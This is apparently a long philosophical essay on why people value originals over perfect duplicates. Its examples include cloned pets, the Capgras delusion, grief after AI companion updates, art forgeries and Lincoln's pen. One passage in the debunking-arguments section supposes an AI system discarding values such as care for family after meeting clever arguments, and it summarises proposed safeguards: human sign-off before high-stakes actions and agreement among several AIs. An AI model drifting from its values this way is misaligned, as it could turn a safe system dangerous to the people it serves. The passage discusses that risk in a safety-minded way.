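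When her cat Chai died at the age of five in 2017, Kelly Anderson wanted her back and took out a loan to buy a $25,000 clone. The clone, Belle, arrived four years later. Anderson told Balzer Vigil that the cats have exactly the same temperament, but that Belle is more outgoing because Chai spent her first months ill and isolated. She is happy with Belle "for being her own cat" and warns other owners that cloning doesn't bring a pet back. The family of the American footballer Tom Brady also gave the clone of their dog Lua a new name, Junie.

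Most evidence about owners' satisfaction is stories like Anderson's, and disappointed owners may be less keen to tell theirs. Viagen's chief executive says his own cloned stallion is remarkably similar to the original, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Refusing a clone is weak evidence that an owner is attached to the individual pet, because a clone isn't a perfect duplicate. She may expect the clone to have a different character, and she knows it won't remember her. She may also object to the price, or to the miscarriages and malformed puppies that Serpell says are part of the process.

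It is also hard to tell why people buy clones. Balzer Vigil points out that an owner might get a closer match by searching for an unrelated animal that looks and behaves like the old one. People who pay for cloning anyway may overestimate how much of a pet's character is genetic. But some may want an animal grown from their own pet's cells, even if a stranger's cat would resemble the pet more. They would then care about a link to the pet's history as well as its qualities, while accepting, as Anderson does, that the clone is a new individual.

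### The Capgras delusion

People with the Capgras delusion believe that an identical or nearly identical impostor has replaced someone they know, often a partner or relative. The delusion is rare and occurs with both brain damage and psychiatric illness, according to *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*. The loved person hasn't changed, so the delusion is the reverse of cloning, where the animal is new and the owner hopes it will seem familiar.

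The leading account of the Capgras delusion comes from Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young, who described it as a kind of inverse prosopagnosia. People with prosopagnosia can't say whose face they are looking at, but some still show a stronger bodily response to familiar faces, such as a rise in skin conductance. As *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* explains, Ellis and Young inferred that the brain handles the identity of a face separately from the feeling that goes with it. They proposed that a woman with the Capgras delusion can still see that a man looks exactly like her husband, but he seems unfamiliar because the usual feeling is missing. Later tests supported them by finding that patients show no stronger bodily response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

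The missing feeling is probably only part of the explanation. A wife who felt nothing for her husband one morning wouldn't normally conclude that he was somebody else. Two-factor theories, which *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* calls very influential, therefore propose a second factor that leads patients to accept such an unlikely idea and keep believing it.

The patient agrees that the man looks just like her husband but denies that he is the same man, so her mistake is about numerical identity. A person can therefore feel sure that she has lost a particular individual while every visible quality stays the same. The missing feeling is normally a response to a familiar face, which a perfect double would also have, so her case doesn't show that the feeling detects someone's history. A healthy wife would presumably feel nothing amiss if someone secretly replaced her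 husband with a duplicate.

Most cases of Capgras delusion involve close relatives, but *Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson's Disease* notes a few reports involving pets and objects. Perhaps a similar feeling helps make a ring seem like one's own, without any belief that the gold has an essence. This is speculative, since a theory based on face recognition doesn't obviously extend to rings.

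### Replika after the update

Users of AI companions, chatbots that people befriend or treat as romantic partners, sometimes sound like Capgras patients. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that after OpenAI replaced one of its models, a student told the company's chief executive that the new one was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Unlike the patients, these users are right that something has changed, but it is less clear whether they have lost a companion or only the way it behaved.

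An early case was Replika, an American companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role play worldwide, and companions that had flirted with their users began to reply "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, and positive posts rose from 24 to 60.

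The researchers also read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to the Replika, and in the other 40, about losing it altogether. So some people seem to have grieved for what their companion used to do without deciding that it was gone.

In a later experiment, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. They rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 if it left their companion cold and uninterested in them, compared with 8 if nothing had changed. The rating for a cold companion fell to 39 if the company let users return to the old version, as Replika eventually did for its earlier customers. This drop could reflect a wish for the old behaviour or for the old companion itself, since reverting would bring back both.

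Another experiment, with 302 users, comes closer to separating the two. Its updates improved the companion's abilities, and participants rated both how much the companion had lost its identity and how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | Loss of identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Much better at understanding language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users at once and loves over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

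De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people mourn because they think the original companion has lost its identity. But the language upgrade increased perceived loss of identity by 70 per cent as much as the love affairs did, and mourning by only 29 per cent as much. Participants could evidently think a companion had become a rather different one without minding very much. They minded more when the change also meant losing their place in its affections. These updates were imagined, though, and the Reddit posts show that real ones can cause much more distress.

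### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people treated it as a companion. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first week or so of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they don't represent ChatGPT users in general.

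*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about the end or disruption of relationships with AI companions. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, Rui could not survive a change of model, even in the same app and under the same name. Others thought their companion could move. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," which is another service. Another planned to go through an entire chat history and "transfer the essence of its generated personality". This treats an essence as something a user can write down and copy, whereas psychologists introduced the idea of an individual's essence to explain why people reject copies.

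Some users thought that their companion still existed, even though it no longer behaved the same way, and that the platform was interfering with it. They attributed generic replies to the stock chatbot interrupting. These users often kept trying to get the companion back, while people who considered the loss final were more likely to reflect on the relationship and move on.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found intense distress among people who thought the companion was intact but trapped. This complicates a proposal about how grief follows an update. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users grieve only after the update changes several of the features by which they recognise a companion and they conclude that the original has gone.

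Users can grieve for an AI companion without believing that it is a person. When the Soulmate companion app shut down in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks questioned its users and found deep grief. She told Scientific American that they knew they had been talking to an AI, but said something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

Users often complained about the manner of GPT-4o's successors, calling them "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, rejects the idea that the newer models had lost empathy. But a new model can be as empathetic as the old one and still sound different.

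Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes a character from whatever has it. Listeners can recognise David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo even if somebody else is playing. Similarly, users may recognise a reply as typical of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without knowing which model or process produced it. The same character could appear in a different system, and a system could remain the same one after its character changed. Loi suggests that users of AI companions may be attached to a recognisable character. If so, a faithful copy on another service should give them back what they loved.

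### Moving a companion

Many Chinese users tried to make such copies in 2026. On 15 July, new rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence", and the chatbots Doubao and Qwen dropped their companion features the same day. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers weren't connected. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 RedNote social network posts about the changes, along with some 3,400 comments and replies. They paraphrase what users wrote to protect their privacy.

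Users copied their companions' character descriptions, prompts and chat histories to other services, with mixed results. One user found that conversation still came naturally and that the companion could use details from earlier chats. Another user's companion seemed unaware of their past and mentioned events that had never happened. One user felt that the change in the companion's manner after the move was like losing a lover for a second time. Another user, who had rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories, felt that the companion had returned.

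Most of the disappointment was therefore with poor copies. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a man tried to move his GPT-4o companion elsewhere and got "a xerox of a Xerox". These users, like people who reject a cloned pet, may have wanted only a closer copy.

A few comments do suggest an attachment to the individual companion. One person, who had talked to the same companion for nearly three years, said that a copy with its memories and character wouldn't necessarily be the same companion. Other users kept the original account while talking to a copy, in case the company restored access. They may have been loyal to the original, or may just have expected it to behave better than the copy.

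AI companions could be a cleaner test than pets, because a company can copy a model and its records exactly. Researchers could tell users that their companion now runs from an exact copy on another computer, that the old files are gone, and that its replies will be the same as before. Anyone who believed this and still felt a loss would have valued something besides the companion's behaviour and memories.

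## The case that the preference is a mistake

A user who felt a loss when an exact copy replaced her AI companion might be confused, and so might an owner who refuses a perfect duplicate of her ring. Most critics of such preferences have written about art. Giombini (2019) notes that some philosophers attribute the preference for original artworks to fetishism, sentimental attachment or snobbery. Those words only express disapproval. The ring's owner could admit to being sentimental without admitting to a mistake, so a critic needs an argument to show that she is making one.

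### If nobody could tell them apart

One argument is about what people can detect:

1. If nobody can ever tell two objects apart, they give everyone the same experiences.
2. An object's value depends only on the experiences it gives people.
3. So two objects that nobody can ever tell apart are equally valuable.

Gregory Currie defends a version of this view for paintings. Bertamini and Blakemore report that he held in 1985 that two pictures differ aesthetically if and only if people can perceive a difference between them, leaving aside cases of forgery and deception. In *Art works, ontology of* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), he suggests that people think they need the original of a painting only because paintings are hard to copy. People can appreciate a novel from any copy with the same words, but a copy of a painting has to match every visible feature. He thinks originals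 would no longer seem indispensable if people could routinely make such copies.

Some evidence supports Currie. Bertamini and Blakemore describe a study at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in which some visitors rated nine original paintings while others rated slides or images on a screen. The originals did better on some ratings, but the responses were largely similar. Bertamini and Blakemore also asked 246 people to imagine seeing a substitute for a famous painting, believing it was the original and unable to tell the difference. A third expected the same experience as with the original, but a fifth said the experience would be completely worthless. That fifth seem to have judged the experience as people who knew about the substitution, and were probably not predicting how they would feel if they believed the painting was the original.

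The philosopher Nelson Goodman replied that people may learn to see differences they can't see yet. Once experts knew which paintings were van Meegeren's, they could compare them with one another instead of grouping them with Vermeer's, and now even amateurs can tell them from Vermeer's. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a copy is indistinguishable, but it doesn't apply to a perfect duplicate, which no one could learn to tell from the original.

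In *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, Robert Hopkins offers a reply that does cover perfect duplicates. He agrees that an aesthetic feature must affect how people experience a work, but denies that they must be able to tell which works have it. He borrows Kendall Walton's example of a society that makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that stand out from the wall to different degrees. Picasso's painting looks violent to us, but people used to guernicas would see it as an unusually flat one and might find it lifeless. So the same surface can look different depending on what viewers take it to be. A viewer could likewise see both an original and its duplicate as ground-breaking, but would be right only about the original. Hopkins says he has shown that this view is possible but has not proved it.

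The ring's owner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she isn't claiming that her ring is more beautiful. Currie allows that originals might still fetch high prices for their "personal and historical interest", as manuscripts do. In *Authenticity and Implicature*, Currie and Robson (2023) denied that authenticity is itself a valuable property, but agreed that a Vermeer and a forged Vermeer differ in financial and artistic value. None of this shows that she is wrong to want the ring from her wedding.

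A critic who applies the argument to her must hold that all value depends on experience, which is hard to accept. Suppose a man secretly despises his wife for thirty years but acts so well that she never suspects. Her experiences are those of a happily married woman, yet most people would think she had lost something important. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, is a more famous example. Many philosophers think it shows that people want more than experiences. But Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reports Tim Mulgan's warning that many undergraduates are unconvinced and that few of those become philosophers, so philosophers may agree partly because students who disagree tend not to stay in the subject.

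The difference between the rings is usually detectable anyway, since a witness could tell the owner which one came out of the machine. If somebody shuffled the rings and no record survived, she couldn't act on her preference, except perhaps by keeping both. Her preference would then be of little use to her, but it wouldn't be a mistake.

### If the essence does not exist

Another argument targets the belief behind the preference:

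1. The owner prefers her ring because she believes it has an essence that the duplicate lacks.
2. The ring has no such essence.
3. A preference that depends on a false belief is a mistake.

Preferring an original is a mistake if the reason is a belief that it carries an admired person's essence. A man who pays extra for Einstein's pen because he expects it to improve his physics has wasted his money. But most people probably aren't like him, and a belief in an admired person's essence can't explain why people prefer an original moon rock.

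Currie doubts that touch explains the value of a Picasso. He supposes that people would value a painting by Picasso above one that Picasso had handled more but not painted. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Carolyn Korsmeyer's book *Things* objects that the Picasso might be the better picture. It instead proposes comparing Picasso's painting with an indistinguishable copy by someone else that Picasso later touched just as much. If people still preferred the one Picasso painted, touch could not be the reason.

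An owner who gives up the idea of an essence might still say that her ring contains the same atoms as it did at the wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, attacks this idea in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008), where he argues against people who think that an exact replica of a person must be somebody else because its atoms are different. He asks readers to imagine swapping two helium atoms in a balloon. In quantum mechanics, he writes, the result is identical to the earlier arrangement, not just similar, so there is no such thing as a "particular atom".

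Physicists reached this idea by counting arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) gives the example of two particles of the same kind and two boxes. If swapping the particles made a new arrangement, there would be two arrangements with one particle in each box, one with both in the left box, and one with both in the right. Quantum particles don't fit that count. They are either bosons or fermions, and two fermions can't be in the same state.

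| Particles | Arrangements that count | Chance of one in each box, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | 1 | 1 |

The physicist Hermann Weyl wrote that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron", and many philosophers have concluded that particles are not individuals. But the encyclopedia also describes an interpretation in which particles are individuals and some of their joint states are unavailable. Both interpretations fit the same experiments, so Yudkowsky claims more than the physics supports when he calls the idea of the same atom "physical nonsense". Still, the owner would be unwise to base her argument on the atoms, because physics gives her no reason to think that the gold atoms in her ring carry labels that the duplicate's atoms lack.

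However, the two rings have different histories even if their matter is indistinguishable. Those histories belong to whole rings, and according to the encyclopedia, philosophers generally accept that everyday objects such as chairs and rocks are individuals, whatever they think about electrons. Since two rings can't be in the same place at once, somebody could in principle follow each one from the beginning.

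Yudkowsky's own account of continuity also gives the owner's preference some support. He writes that a person's present self resembles their past self because of cause and effect, not because the atoms are the same. The original ring has a causal link to the wedding, but so does the duplicate, through the machine's scan. Yudkowsky also speaks of "continuity of information", which a good scan would preserve. Physics doesn't determine which of these links the owner should care about.

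### If the preference evolved for something else

Even an owner with no false beliefs about the ring might be unable to say why its history matters to her. A debunking argument tries to undermine such a conviction by explaining where it came from. Kahane sets out the general form, which applies to the ring like this:

1. The owner is convinced that her ring is worth more than the duplicate because of a mechanism that evolved for avoiding disease, tracking kinds or detecting fraud.
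2. That mechanism does not track what is valuable.
3. So her conviction is unjustified.

All three origins are plausible. People who avoid things that sick people have touched catch fewer diseases, people who look past a snake's colouring to its kind are less likely to misjudge which snakes are dangerous, and people who distrust copies are harder to cheat. Debunking arguments cast doubt on a belief by pointing to its origin. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), which discusses what these arguments mean for AI, illustrates them with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have grounds for it.

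There is little evidence that a mechanism of this sort causes the owner's conviction. Kahane calls the causal premise of evolutionary debunking arguments "extremely ambitious", because the mechanism must leave no room for good reasons. Here, critics can't even say which of the three mechanisms is responsible. Gelman thinks essentialism arises from several general abilities together, including attention to history and the ability to tell appearance from reality. In her view, these abilities did not emerge to produce essentialism, and each is useful in its own right. Attention to history, for instance, also helps children work out who owns what.

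The origin of a conviction matters less if the owner has a reason for it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because a painful skin disease made him loathe himself. Even if that were true, a critic would have to find fault with Marx's reasons. If the owner says she wants the ring because her husband gave it to her, the critic has to explain why that is a bad reason. The critic could try to debunk that reason too, and the owner will eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition, but so will everyone else, whatever they value.

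The main trouble with the evolutionary argument is that it applies to too many values. Evolution also explains why people love their children, fear death and mind their own pain. Kahane mentions that people's sense of physical beauty may have evolved to help them find fertile mates without parasites. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the love of a ring, it should discredit these values too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to debunk the special concern people have for family and friends, but exempt their own belief in impartial benevolence. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes this strategy as unstable, since the same argument would work against their own view, and any defence of that view would also protect ordinary morality.

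Debunking arguments also assume that there is a truth about value for people to miss. Dale and Saad point out that nobody would bother to make such an argument about etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what counts as good manners. What a ring is worth to its owner may well be like this, in which case she can't be wrong about it in the way she could be wrong about baobabs. Dale and Saad add that values which depend on attitudes can still be challenged. If someone would give up a value after learning all the facts, including where it came from, then on some views those facts count against it. An owner who learned that her feeling for the ring came from an instinct about germs might stop caring about it, but she might just as easily value it as much as before.

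The argument works better against beliefs about facts than against values. If someone won't wear a sterilised sweater because he feels it is dangerous, and an instinct for avoiding disease explains that feeling, he should stop trusting the feeling. He can also check the sweater for germs with a microscope, but nobody can check the value of a wedding ring that way.

An AI system might change its values after encountering a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is sound. Dale and Saad imagine developers training a system to respond correctly to well-supported examples, such as the argument that people undervalue animals because of tribal instincts. The system might then discard other values that come from those instincts, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad recommend building systems that change their values too little rather than too much, because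 a bad response to these arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while a good one would not make a dangerous system safe. They also suggest having systems ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action, or giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. They don't discuss originals and copies, but by their reasoning a system that encountered a clever argument against valuing keepsakes should be slow to act on it.

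### Racial essences and outsiders' sweaters

A critic might object that the thinking behind the preference does harm, whether or not the preference is correct. The habit of mind that might make a loved one's ring precious may also lie behind caste rules about sharing food and people's refusal to wear a homeless person's washed sweater. Gelman calls essentialism a "double-edged sword" and says it has contributed to some of the worst conflicts in history. In studies she reviews, children who believed more strongly in racial essences tended to like Black children less. There is also causal evidence, since children whom researchers led to think in essentialist terms shared less with members of other groups.

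Gelman also cites research in which essentialism reduced prejudice about body weight and same-sex attraction. One proposed explanation is that people who think a trait is inborn don't blame anyone for choosing it. But they may also overlook the disadvantages a group faces and attribute its low status to some inner defect.

The harm done by belief in racial essences counts against valuing a ring only if the same habit of mind causes both and giving up the ring would weaken that habit. Neither seems likely. A person who believes in racial essences treats the members of a group as alike, while the ring's owner refuses to treat even identical objects as interchangeable. A study that found more racial essentialism among people who treasure keepsakes would strengthen the critic's case, but it wouldn't show whether one caused the other.

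Essentialism can also be reduced more directly, without taking away the objects children are attached to. Gelman reports that Israeli and Arab children in integrated schools became less essentialist as they grew older, by becoming more aware of ethnicity rather than by ignoring it.

The objection is much stronger when the preference insults someone. A buyer who rejects a house because a family of a certain race once lived there, but would accept an exact duplicate, also cares about an object's history. His preference is wrong because of what it expresses about the family and how it treats them, whereas the ring's owner insults nobody by keeping her ring.

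## The case that the preference is a genuine value

The ring's owner can truthfully tell her critics that only the original was at her wedding, without mentioning essences, atoms or instincts. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a fact like that can make an object more valuable in its own right.

### Value in itself and value for its own sake

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The main obstacle is the philosopher G. E. Moore's assumption that such value depends only on a thing's internal (or intrinsic) properties, and not on its history or relations (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999, *A Distinction in Value*). The assumption is easy to miss because "in itself" and "for its own sake" are both among the traditional phrases for a single kind of value, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic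 vs. Extrinsic Value*.

Let I(x) stand for an object's internal properties and V(x) for its final value. Moore's assumption is that

V(x) = f(I(x))

A ring and its perfect duplicate have the same internal properties, so they must have the same final value. Moore accepted this, holding that anything exactly like a valuable thing is equally valuable. The owner could then have reason to prefer the original only as a means to something else, such as remembering her wedding.

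In 1983 Christine Korsgaard argued that this view treats two distinctions as one. As Langton (2007) explains, the first is whether a thing has value in itself or gets it from another source. The second is whether people value the thing as an end or as a means. People could therefore value a thing as an end even if its value comes from something else. Korsgaard's example was a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people never felt cold, but someone who longs for a mink won't accept a warmer plastic parka instead.

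Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept her conclusion but not her argument, which relies on the idea that people's desires are the source of a coat's value. In their comparison with chess, a move is legal because people adopted certain rules, but a player checks whether it is legal by looking at the board. Similarly, desires might explain why anything has value at all, even if people only ever desired things for internal features such as beauty. Refuting Moore requires an example of an object that people value for its relations to other things.

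### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that there may be such objects. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that declared slaves in the rebel states free. The pen has served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that "the world is richer" because it still exists. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Pen used by Abraham Lincoln to sign the Emancipation Proclamation* records that Lincoln gave the pen to the abolitionist George Livermore in January 1863 and that the society has owned it since 1911. Another pen from the same maker might have all the same internal properties and be worth nothing to a museum.

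Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana. They also mention Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun and original works of art. Each has a causal link to some person or event that matters, and its value comes from that link. If R(x) stands for an object's relations and history, the rival to Moore's assumption is

V(x) = f(I(x), R(x))

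A duplicate shares the original's intrinsic properties (I) but not its relational properties (R), such as its history, so the two can differ in value. This account doesn't require the original to contain an essence. A person can value a dress because it was Diana's without believing that anything of her remains in the cloth.

A defender of Moore might say the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but that people who idolise her don't regard it simply as useful. They compare the dress to John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it. People who could never go there might still value it. The wilderness is the better example because visiting would spoil it, whereas Diana's admirers want to get close to the dress.

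Moore's defender could also say that the valuable thing is the fact that Diana's dress exists. Diana is part of that fact, so the fact's value would depend only on what is internal to it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, since the dress's existence matters only because the dress does. Unlike Kagan, they also doubt that people who value such an object must think it makes the world better, since those people may think only that nobody should destroy it.

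In their view, philosophers look for a valuable fact because they assume that valuing something means preferring or promoting it, and people can promote only states of affairs. But people also cherish, protect and respect things. The ring's owner, for example, wears her ring and looks after it, and she would find it odd to hear that she was promoting its existence.

### Whether the value is only sentimental

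Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that all three famous examples fail by the standards of the philosophers who use them. His argument about the pen goes like this:

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because it was once useful.
2. It was useful because something else, the end of slavery, was valuable.
3. So the pen has value because of the value of something else, which means that it isn't valuable for its own sake.

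The dress has the same problem, since it would lose its appeal if Diana had been a villain. Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value. By this he means that they can arouse people's feelings, which makes them valuable for particular people but not from an impartial point of view. He admits that his argument may not apply to the untouched wilderness.

The third step is doubtful. A man might start looking after his late brother's widow only because he loved his brother, and later come to care about her for her own sake. His love for his brother explains why she matters to him, but she is still the one he cares about. Similarly, the ring could matter for its own sake, even though the marriage is the reason it matters.

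The owner could also accept most of what Tucker says. She doesn't claim that the universe would be poorer without her ring, and he says that sentimental value can be important and needn't be mawkish. But she would object to defining it as a power to arouse feelings, because a duplicate she mistook for her ring would arouse the same feelings. Tucker adds that sentimental value comes from a relationship between a person and a thing. That might exclude the duplicate, but only if the ring's history counts.

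### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person with this bias values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for the value in it. Suppose a city destroys a fine statue because the sculptor needs the material for a slightly better one. Cohen thought that anyone happy with this would be treating the first statue as a mere container of beauty. He admitted that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

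Cohen had two other grounds for conservatism, according to Bader's (2013) review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's essay. One is the personal value a thing has through its relationship to someone, and the other is the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything. But Cohen wrote mostly about particular value.

Cohen's bias has limits, which Bader expresses with a formula. If v is the value in a thing and Δ is the extra weight it gets for being an existing particular, people should replace x with y only if

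v(y) − v(x) > Δ(x)

Suppose the old statue has a value of 10 and an extra weight of 3. A new statue with a value of 12 shouldn't replace it, but one with a value of 14 should. Bader points out that the new statue gets its own extra weight once it exists. If the city wrongly installs the statue worth 12, it will count for 15, against 13 for the one it replaced. People who were right to oppose the change would have to welcome it afterwards. They would also have to refuse to exchange the new statue for the one worth 14, although choosing that one would have been right at the start.

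Bader concludes that Cohen shouldn't have treated particularity as additional value. He finds it more promising to hold that existing things have a status people should respect. This view avoids the odd results, but it no longer determines how much better a replacement must be.

Nebel (2021) objects in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's principle protects the wrong things. It gives people a reason to preserve sandcastles for ever, and to hold on to a pleasant sensation when they could have a better one. It also protects replacements. Nebel imagines that scholars find a fake, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Since the fake exists and has some value, Cohen's principle favours keeping it, even if destroying it would bring back the book Aristotle wrote.

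The duplicate ring raises the same problem. Once the machine has made it, there are two valuable rings, and Cohen's principle is a reason not to melt either. But it gives the owner no reason to wear one rather than the other. To justify that choice, she needs his idea of personal value, which he developed less.

Samuel Scheffler's version of conservatism fits her case better. As Nebel describes it, people have reason to preserve the valuable things that they value, and valuing something involves being attached to it. The owner has had thirty years to become attached to her ring and no time to become attached to a duplicate made this morning. But if someone had secretly switched the rings ten years ago, she might have grown attached to the duplicate, since Nebel accepts that loyalties can move to a replacement over time. She would have believed throughout that she was wearing the ring from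 her wedding, however, so it isn't obvious which ring she would have been attached to.

Nebel proposes that people should preserve things that deserve care for their own sake when preservation is good for those things. This explains well why it is wrong to replace one person with another, because a new person's happiness doesn't benefit the one who died. Nebel thinks the proposal may also apply to sculptures, since grinding up a sculpture seems bad for it. It does less to explain the preference for the original ring, because even if things can be good or bad for a ring, the owner could take the duplicate without harming the original.

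A person may not need a special bias towards existing things to prefer her original ring to a duplicate. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases if it is a source of final value. On that view, the original ring is worth more than the duplicate.

### Irreplaceability and love

An object can have value because of its history and still be replaceable. Nebel imagines someone who loses one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that was equally hers. It isn't obvious that this person has more to regret than someone who loses one ten-dollar note and finds another. Erich Hatala Matthes argued in 2013 that an object need not be irreplaceable to have historical value, and that old objects matter because they offer a connection with the past. Thomas (2021), in *Authenticity and Contact Value*,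 reports Matthes's view that such objects would lose much of their appeal if people could travel in time.

The ring would be hard to replace because its owner wants the one that her husband put on her finger at their wedding, and no other ring has that history. If he had given her two rings that day and a thief took one, the other might console her completely. Christopher Grau has similarly argued that a shared history can make a person or an object irreplaceable, because a substitute was never part of it.

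Love for people is the clearest example of caring about a particular individual. Nebel contrasts it with a speech in Plato's *Symposium*, in which Diotima argues that one person's beauty is the same as another's, so a lover should learn to love beauty itself. A husband who took her advice would have no reason to stay with his wife if he met someone more beautiful.

Philosophers give different explanations of why it would be a mistake to accept a perfect duplicate in place of someone you love. Niko Kolodny argues that love is a way of valuing a relationship, so a man's reason for loving his wife is that she is his wife and they have a history together. David Velleman argues that love is a response to the value someone has as a person. Everyone has this value, but it isn't a kind that lets us compare people and exchange one for another.

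These accounts seem to differ if a machine copies the wife. On Kolodny's view, her husband lacks his usual reason to love the copy, because he has no history with her. On Velleman's view, the copy has the same value as any other person, so it is harder to say why he should love only the original. Kolodny's account also extends more easily to the ring, which is not a person but was part of a marriage.

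A critic could say that love is also a bias, though a fortunate one, and that a perfectly rational person would accept an equally good replacement for their spouse. Few people would find this more believable than the view that they have good reason to love the person they married. But the comparison gives the ring's owner only limited support, because a husband would suffer if his wife left him for his copy, while a ring wouldn't suffer if it were replaced. Her case for the ring therefore depends on its place in her marriage.

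### Why genuine old things matter

Museum visitors often have no relationship with the people who made or owned the objects they admire. Carolyn Korsmeyer argues that being genuine is itself a source of aesthetic value, because a genuine old object can give people a thrill that a replica can't. According to Matthes's *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*, Korsmeyer holds that believing an object is genuine changes how it feels to perceive it. She gives touch a special role because she thinks touching an old object connects a person with others who touched it.

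This differs from contagion, though it sounds similar, because a chain of people who touched the same thing can exist whether or not anything passed along it. Liao and colleagues use Korsmeyer's work to argue that contagion effects on judgments of art are not "unambiguously irrational". One reason is that knowledge often affects how people perceive things. Another is that the feeling for a genuine object resembles other emotions that don't transfer to a substitute, such as love.

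Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys about Grayson Perry's tapestries don't show whether such feelings are appropriate, but they say that anyone who calls the effect irrational must explain it or explain it away. This demand is too strong, because many people can share a mistake. Their argument does establish the more modest point that a feeling can start in magical thinking and still have a reasonable object.

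Matthes objects that touch can't explain which objects people care about. One of Lincoln's socks would put visitors in touch with him just as well as the manuscript of the Gettysburg Address does, but only the manuscript draws crowds. He also doubts that people need original material to experience history. A science museum in Vermont plays artificial recordings of what local wildlife would have sounded like at different times, and he finds they can transport a listener to the past. An antiques dealer in New Orleans who loves the worn look of old clocks told the anthropologist Shannon Lee Dawdy that he cleans the dirtiest ones and then fakes the wear.

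The sock is the stronger objection. The birdsong shows that a replica can do some of what an original does, but a listener who enjoyed it might still prefer a real recording from the period if one existed.

Thomas also objects that authenticity can't be what people value. To call something authentic is only to say that it really has some property it appears to have, so even a bucket of motor oil can be authentic. He compares authenticity to perfect condition, which makes a beautiful vase worth more but adds no value to a worthless one. Fans value Ernest Hemingway's typewriter because it was his, and don't care whether it is an authentic Royal Quiet Deluxe.

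Thomas proposes replacing authenticity with "contact value", which an object has when it connects people to something in a way they appreciate. The connection may be causal, as with a house and its builders. It may also come from the object's purpose or use, as with Lincoln's pen and the end of slavery, or from what the object symbolises, as with a flag. An object can have contact value even if nobody has touched it before. For example, people rushed to collect untouched pieces of the meteor that fell over Chelyabinsk in Russia.

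### Which histories matter

Every object has a unique history, including the duplicate ring. The duplicate might be the first atom-for-atom copy anyone ever made, and a physicist might treasure it for that. But a unique history isn't enough to make an object precious, since every coin has one and people don't treasure every coin.

Michael Zimmerman raised a similar worry about rare stamps. He asked why a stamp's rarity should give it final value when its usefulness for sending letters, which is also a relational property, doesn't. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the same question arises for internal properties, since only some of a painting's internal properties make it valuable. Moore's followers also need a further theory to say which ones.

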